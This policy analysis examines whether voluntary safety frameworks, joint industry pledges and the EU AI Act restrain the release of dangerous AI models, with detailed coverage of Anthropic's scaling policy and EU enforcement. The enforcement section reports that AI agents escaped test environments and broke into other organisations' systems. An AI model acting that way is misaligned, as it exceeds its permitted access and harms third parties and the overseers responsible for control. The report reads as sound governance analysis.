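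Whether the policy forbids release or relies on disclosure therefore depends on the threshold. Past the weapons thresholds, Anthropic could not publish a model's weights without breaking its promise about classifiers. At the threshold for automated AI research, the company plans to pursue experimental security projects, log all critical AI development and scan the logs for threats, assess its models' behaviour, and publish the results. None of this obliges it to hold a model back, except in the situations tied to competitors. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trustees must also approve the report.

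### Lost trust and the honesty defence

Many people had taken the pause commitment more literally than Anthropic now wanted them to. A commenter under the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees distinguished the policy from any vague promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and said that outsiders should hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, a critical essay, asks how far Anthropic broke promises and how far it had benefited from people who acted on them. The second question matters because a promise can attract recruits and goodwill for years before the company has to give anything up to keep it. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, people ought to put less trust in its next one.

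Williams and Freund make a similar complaint in milder terms. They accept that the exception had always made the commitment conditional, but note that Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and did not correct people who thought so. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some might now cite its example to weaken their own without adding anything like Risk Reports. They also argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

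The comment appeared under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay in which Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change. He recalls helping to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. One aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards by having them say in advance that certain models would be unsafe without them. Williams and Freund report another argument for the rewrite, that a company has an incentive not to notice it has crossed a threshold when crossing it triggers enormous costs.

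Williams and Freund support the change on balance. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the extra risk from its own models; or drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more. They prefer the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

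This defence answers the charge of dishonesty better than the charge of weakness. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly breaking it, but the promise may still have been useful, even to people who doubted it. Williams and Freund themselves say that it raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause could have galvanised other companies and governments. A company that admits to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report but announces a launch anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

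### A threshold met and a voluntary delay

The new policy had its first serious test in the autumn of 2026. Under version 3.4, one way to meet the threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. A year at double speed brings two normal years' growth, which is $9^2 = 81$ times.

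In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which examined the unredacted report and other private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. On the illustrative baseline, that factor gives roughly 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not quite been crossed.

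METR's review counts in favour of the new arrangement because an outside body saw private evidence and publicly disagreed with the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. In safety documentation dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged that a newly released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Anthropic therefore released its newest model at almost the same time as it declared its most serious threshold met, and nothing in the policy's basic plan for that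 threshold prevented the release.

On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive set out principles for legislation and described steps the company was already taking, which he called voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend). It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. *Anthropic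 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes these measures as a pause in general releases, but the most definite details in the reports are about training.

Nine months after deleting its promise to hold back, Anthropic thus did so voluntarily. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the people who chose it want it to. Under the old policy, the pause would have ended when the safeguards met a stated standard, whereas this one ends when Anthropic is satisfied. The delay could still suggest that the written commitment never mattered much, since the company's leaders act on their own view of the danger. It also counts slightly against the collective action argument, because Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

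### Who can rewrite Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its safety framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a change can take effect without advance notice. By contrast, the 1963 test ban treaty requires a country to give the other parties three months' notice before withdrawing.

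The Trust has more than a right to be consulted. It generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public. The seven founders, through a company of their own, have 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets these arrangements as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If that is correct, the Trust can protect the policy from a chief executive who wants to move quickly, but not from a determined majority inside the company.

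In practice, Anthropic has changed the policy quickly. Five of the nine versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of those changes strengthened oversight, and Anthropic has good reason to keep the document up to date. But the approval process did not stop the board from removing the central commitment, and nobody outside the company had a vote.

Outsiders get a good record of what happened. Anthropic keeps its old versions online and has marked up the changes in several of them. It also commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its main procedures, though the review doesn't cover whether the results were safe. Critics could attack the removal of the pause within days because they could compare the texts. This creates real pressure, but only after the decision has been made, which is late if the decision is to publish weights.

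### How twelve frameworks score

Other companies' frameworks are mostly vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of them for SaferAI, a research organisation. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Two more checked the scores. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

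| Framework | Overall | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

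The absolute scores look worse than they are because Stelling and colleagues deliberately measured a young industry against the practices of older ones. The last row is more informative because it shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score three times the median. The difficulty of the science therefore can't fully explain the low scores.

The grades measure what companies wrote, not what they do. A company could earn good marks for naming a threshold it had set far too high, and a careful company whose document lacked detail would do badly. The authors also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for the version of its framework that still included the pause. The current version would probably lose marks for firmness and might gain some for external review.

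Most of the companies kept discretion over steps as serious as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often left it unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and when a company doesn't list its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

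### Publishing weights at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Of these four companies, Meta had the plainest rule against publication in its 2025 framework. If Meta judged that a model would significantly help someone towards one of the catastrophes on its list, it would not release the model until it had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such a catastrophe, Meta would stop development. Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models, so the rule could affect what it released. However, the rule counted only risks that Meta itself judged to be "net new".

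OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before the company deploys any model that reaches its "High" level of capability. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, and it makes the requirement unusually hard to meet because users can remove the safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of "High". This was a sensible way to apply an if-then rule to weights, and it shows that OpenAI used the framework in a real decision, though not what the company would have done with a worse result.

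Google DeepMind's framework treats theft as the main risk to model weights. It recommends a level of security for the weights of models that reach each dangerous capability. Publishing those weights would defeat the purpose of securing them, so the recommendation implies restraint, but it does not directly ban release. Stelling and colleagues found that the company relied more than Meta did on discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

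All four companies can amend their frameworks without anyone else's consent. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. xAI's draft framework set thresholds at specific levels of capability, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI removed all the thresholds from the final framework, which it published in August. Stelling and colleagues don't say why. They add that xAI had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

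## What have joint pledges by developers added?

A company that makes a pledge with its rivals can't change the text alone, and it has some reason to expect them to hold back too. Twenty AI developers have accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments since the Seoul summit of May 2024, and smaller groups of mostly American companies made pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026. Only the Seoul pledge includes a promise not to release a model that is too dangerous.

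### What the Seoul signatories promised

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 companies by February 2025, up from 16 when the British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024.

Each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its most capable models and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds. It would develop or deploy a model further only if it judged the remaining risk to be below them, and if no safeguards could achieve this, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

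Taken literally, this is a strong promise. Publishing a model's weights is a way of deploying it, so a signatory could not publish a model whose risks would become intolerable once users removed the safeguards. The promise makes no exception for when a competitor releases a similar model.

However, each company chooses its own thresholds, and that choice can determine whether the promise affects the release of weights at all. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which define how much harm is too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals have a 4% chance of causing $1 billion of damage through hacking in a given year, and a developer will tolerate an increase of one percentage point. Selling filtered access to a new model might raise the chance to 4.5%, while publishing its weights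 might raise it to 7%. Only publication would cross the risk threshold, even though the model's capability is the same in both cases.

The Seoul pledge describes a risk threshold, but most companies have written only capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, and recommend using them mainly to choose capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave every framework a low score for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The promise not to deploy depends on that definition, and it is the part of the pledge that signatories have done least to fulfill.

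At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU declared that they also intended to define thresholds. But no government or other third party gained the power to interpret the companies' commitments or penalise a company for ignoring them. On Abbott and colleagues' scales of legalisation, the pledge is low on obligation, has no delegation, and is precise about little except the duty to publish a document.

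### Who signed, and what they published

The signatories include several developers that publish their models' weights, such as Meta, the French company Mistral AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government stressed in its press release that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined the promise about when not to develop or deploy a model. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

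METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists who has published a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which the organisation updated in December 2025, compares the contents of the published ones. Together they give this picture for that month:

| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
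| A framework without at least one of those elements | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 developers had published a framework, and only six had written down roughly what all 20 had promised. Two months later, Anthropic removed its pause commitment.

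The gaps are a problem for release restraint because all of the six companies with no framework except Inflection AI are known for publishing weights. The six include all three Chinese signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important publishers of weights, never signed. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory requires the "critical" actors to adopt a norm, but several of them either did not sign or signed without publishing a framework.

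A company may also publish a framework but do little to implement it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how far leading companies had implemented their frameworks. Of five signatories, it recorded two as having substantially done so, based on those companies' own survey answers. It recorded another as still in progress, and the extent was unclear for the other two.

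### Whether the promise has held anything back

There is no well-known case of a signatory withholding a model and citing the Seoul pledge as its reason. The closest case is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company kept from public use in the spring of 2026 because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The decision is easy to explain without the pledge, because Anthropic already had its own framework and an obvious reason to worry about a model so good at finding software flaws. When Anthropic delayed training its next model that November, its chief executive called the step voluntary and unilateral, so the company probably did not see the delay as a duty it shared with the 19 other signatories.

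Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in March 2025 shows how much the pledge leaves to each company. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google reported that the model was notably better at helping with serious cyberattacks and had passed an "early warning alert threshold". The release was not a breach, because Google sets its alert level below the level at which its framework recommends safeguards. But Google chose both levels and ran the tests, and no outside body had the authority to check the gap between them.

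Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is harder to judge. In Seoul it had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below a threshold, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it concluded that a company should not bind itself in this way when others were racing ahead. No one is responsible for ruling on whether this broke the Seoul pledge. A critic could say it did, and Anthropic could reply that it had only revised its view of which risks are intolerable, which the pledge lets each company decide.

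Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, for which a joint pledge is a standard remedy. Its main American competitors had made the same promise in the Seoul commitments, yet Anthropic still regarded its own promise as unilateral. Its leaders evidently did not expect those competitors to keep their word, or at least did not want to depend on it. A developer would notice if a rival published dangerous weights, but not if the rival skimped on testing or trained a dangerous model in private.

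### The 2023 White House commitments

Compliance with an earlier pledge has been properly checked. In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to test models before release, share information about dangers, protect weights, reward people who report flaws, help users identify AI-generated content, report on their models' limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

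None of these commitments is a promise to withhold a model. The commitment on weights is to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights from theft and careless access by staff, so a company could publish its weights without breaking it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The scoring excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

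| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average on protecting weights | 17% |

The result for weights comes from three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Together, the 16 companies earned about eight of a possible 48 points. Eleven of the companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

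These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also had less at stake than a frontier laboratory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and mainly criticize the pledge itself, because nobody had created a way to monitor it. The public could not find out whether most companies were protecting their model weights.

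The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and each scored at least 60%. Membership may encourage good behaviour, but these companies also have the largest safety teams and the most practice at publishing documents, which could explain their scores. The study covers only one period, so it can't show whether any company changed its behaviour because of the pledge. The study recommends that signatories to future pledges report after six months on what they have done, partly so that outsiders can judge whether the pledges had an effect.

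### The 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

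1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

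The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

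The Accord also sets no rules on who may do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define independence, so a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the gap is real. Two signatories could both meet the December deadline with audits of very different quality.

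The Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on release restraint. It adds outside auditors, but it has no threshold and no promise to hold a model back. If an auditor reported that a model was dangerous, the company would still decide whether to release it. Monitoring during deployment is also impossible for downloaded copies, and Meta and Nvidia have both published model weights.

### What a shared text adds

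The best evidence that a joint pledge changed what developers do is the growth in the number of safety frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three. By December 2025 there were twelve, including those Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. Some companies would have written one eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the Seoul pledge. Missing a deadline that journalists and competitors know about is embarrassing, at least for companies that care about their reputation in Washington, London or Brussels. Mistral and Zhipu missed it and were evidently less concerned about embarrassment.

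The pledge also gave companies a common outline, which makes their frameworks easier to compare. Because the companies had answered similar questions, METR could tabulate which of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment (nine did) and development (eight did). Without that outline, a company could more easily leave out an awkward part without anyone noticing.

The companies mostly just wrote a document, which took little effort. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about shallow agreements applies here, because a company could satisfy much of the Seoul pledge without giving up a single release. Companies that ignored the pledge faced no penalty beyond appearing on METR's list. Even Responsible Care had an association that could, in theory, expel members, whereas the Seoul signatories have no association, no procedure for expulsion and no agreed way to leave.

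The pledges have outlasted the governments that obtained them. The British government that co-hosted the Seoul summit lost office within two months. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' 2023 commitments remained in place. This is weak evidence that the pledges are durable, since a company doesn't have to do anything to leave a voluntary text in place.

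Legislators can turn a joint pledge into binding rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks for national rules. METR compares passages from California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with the companies' frameworks, and they are clearly similar. The Californian law requires large developers to publish a framework, describe their thresholds in it and comply with it. The European code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The drafters may have taken these ideas from the companies' frameworks, several of which were older than the Seoul pledge. They were also free to copy the duty to publish a framework without the promise not to deploy.

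## Does the EU AI Act make a developer withhold a dangerous model?

The European code repeats the promise not to deploy a dangerous model. The code is an optional way of complying with the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that binds any company offering a general-purpose model in Europe. The Act does not expressly order a developer to keep a dangerous model off the market. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks. Developers initially decide how much risk is too much, but the European Commission can intervene when they fail to meet these requirements.

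### When a model carries systemic risk

Imagine a developer planning a language model with 400 billion weights, to be trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's legal status depends mainly on how much computing the training takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that works for many large language models:

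$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $P$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. The imagined model needs $6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13})$, or $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is only a rule of thumb. A model trained with ten times as much computation, but only to transcribe speech, would not count as general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

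Under Article 51 of the Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to be among the most advanced and therefore to carry systemic risk. The imagined model is well above that threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The developer will usually learn this before training starts, because it has to reserve the computing in advance. The Commission can therefore know about a model months before anyone can publish it.

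The developer can contest the classification by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced. It can't cite its safeguards as grounds, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. But the Commission regards "most advanced" as a level of capability that can change. As the frontier advances, a developer could argue that a new model with today's capabilities no longer belongs in the category, even if those capabilities are still as dangerous.

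If the developer trains a smaller model to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation, the smaller model's count also leaves out the computing that went into the large one, though it must include the computing used to generate any private training text. A distilled model with 20 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, an eighth of the threshold, before adding the computing used to generate that text. Once someone has noticed such a model, the Commission can still designate it as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

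### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. In the July 2026 text reprinted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" from its development, its placing on the market or its use;
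- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties mentions withholding a model, though the duty to mitigate could require it. If the imagined model could help a novice make a biological weapon, keeping the weights private might be the only mitigation that works, because a downloaded copy would lack the filters of a hosted service. However, Article 55 sets no limit on the risk that may remain. The developer could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, count that as mitigation and publish the weights. A regulator or court might disagree, but the article contains no number or named test they could cite. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the duty to mitigate is high on obligation and delegation but low on precision about when a developer must withhold a model.

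The Act clearly covers publishing a model's weights. The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository for download as one way of placing it on the market. This applies even if the model is free, provided the developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and it applies wherever the developer is based. The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

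People who modify a published model mostly fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, they become responsible as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the imagined model, that would be $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The group that changed Qwen 2's answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang used about 0.03% of the original training time. The same proportion here would be about $10^{22}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of the threshold.

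Someone who removes a model's safeguards will therefore rarely take over the duty to mitigate. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This seems to imply that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including fine-tuning that uses little compute and removes the safeguards. If so, the developer has to assess the model as it will be after others modify it, which makes publication harder to justify. The guidelines do not state that conclusion outright and do not bind the courts.

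### The decision on acceptable risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished drafting in July 2025, fills part of the gap in Article 55. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk. A signatory identifies the model's risks, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model and compares the results with criteria set in advance. It may go ahead with developing the model, placing it on the market or using it only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable".

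If the model's risks are not acceptable, the signatory has to act before it proceeds. It can add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict the model, withdraw it, or keep it off the market. This is the closest thing in the European rules to a ban on dangerous releases.

The signatory makes this decision itself. It writes its own criteria, normally as tiers of capability, and judges which tier the model has reached. The Seoul pledge has the same weakness, because each company chooses its own thresholds. But under the code, a signatory must also justify its criteria, leave a margin of safety for the limits of its tests, and explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A developer that set an absurdly high threshold would have to defend it to officials who can fine the company.

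The code's examples of safety measures also include staged access, such as not offering the weights for download at first. It asks signatories to choose safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to distribute the model. A developer that planned to publish the weights could hardly meet that standard with a filter that runs on its own servers. The code still leaves room for publication, since the duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes them.

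The report can come too late for a model whose weights are published. A signatory has to give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, and in some cases can send a shorter version first. If officials find a serious mistake a week later, the developer can still correct a hosted model, but not the copies that people have downloaded.

Anthropic signed the code in the summer of 2025 and removed the pause commitment from its own framework the following February. The code's rule on unacceptable risk still applied to Anthropic and its main American competitors. Anthropic could not delete that rule, but it could change its view of what risk is acceptable, or stop adhering to the code and defend another method of compliance.

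### Signatories and refusers

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and several smaller companies had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories. The European Commission has since said that most of the relevant developers have signed.

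The code covers Mistral better than the Seoul pledge did. Mistral had published no safety framework ten months after the Seoul deadline, but the code requires it to write one for any model with systemic risk and give it to the AI Office. The absence of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba from the code is a bigger problem, because all three have been among the most important publishers of model weights.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Article 55. It has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with the code's. Because the code requires developers to decide before release whether a model's risk is acceptable, a company that hasn't signed would in effect have to explain what it does instead. It can also expect more requests for information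 and for access to its models, and it can't cite adherence to the code as a reason for a lower fine.

Signing the code does not prove compliance. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the European Commission treated signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the law gives the longest grace period to older models, including those whose weights are already public.

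### The Commission's powers and downloaded weights

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require mitigation, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines. Mitigation orders, restrictions, recalls and fines all achieve more with a hosted model than with published weights.

| Power | Hosted model | Weights already downloaded |
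|---|---|---|
| Request information | The developer has to answer | The same |
| Evaluate the model | The developer has to give access | Officials can also test a public copy |
| Require mitigation | The developer can change the service for every user | The developer can improve only later versions |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | The developer can cut off European users | The developer can remove its own files, but private copies remain |
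| Fine | A penalty, and the developer can also end the harm | A penalty, while the harm may continue |

Under Article 93 in the European Commission's text of the Act, the Commission can "request" that a developer mitigate a risk or restrict or recall a model, but a developer that refuses can be fined. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can request a restriction or recall without such an evaluation, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate.

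The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision. This could turn a voluntary delay, such as a developer's promise to keep a model's weights private until it has better safeguards, into a legal duty that the developer could not end on its own. There is no public example of this, but it is the mechanism in the Act that comes closest to writing restraint into law.

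The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, while a small laboratory backed by a rich investor might risk only €15 million. The small laboratory could easily treat the fine as a price worth paying, as parents in Haifa did when day-care centres fined them for late pickups. The threat of a fine has to deter a developer before it publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall them afterwards.

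Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission still has a good chance of learning about a dangerous model in time, because officials receive a notification and may have discussed the model with the developer for months. But if they haven't acted by the day of publication, the law can do little about the copies already in circulation.

The Commission's capacity is another limit. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office does have outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts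 and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel could be particularly useful for exposing developers that skimp on tests.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, and the Commission said before August 2026 that these would continue and perhaps intensify. The Commission first used its new powers later that month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release.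 She did not name the companies.

In October the Commission reportedly sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, AI agents at both companies had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

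In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company had been fined or ordered to restrict a model over the incidents.

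The planned cases depend on how far the Act applies to research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers therefore conclude that it does not cover accidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

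The texts support both sides. The exclusion is explicit, and a law about products on a market does not obviously govern laboratory experiments. But Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. The guidelines also treat later versions by the same developer as the same model, which would make it hard to exempt tests on a new version of a model already on sale. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also rules out an exception for purely internal use of models with systemic risk.

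The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model the developer has never put on the market in any form, and weakest for one it is already selling. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that research outside the exceptions must meet all of the Act's requirements. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle where the boundary lies.

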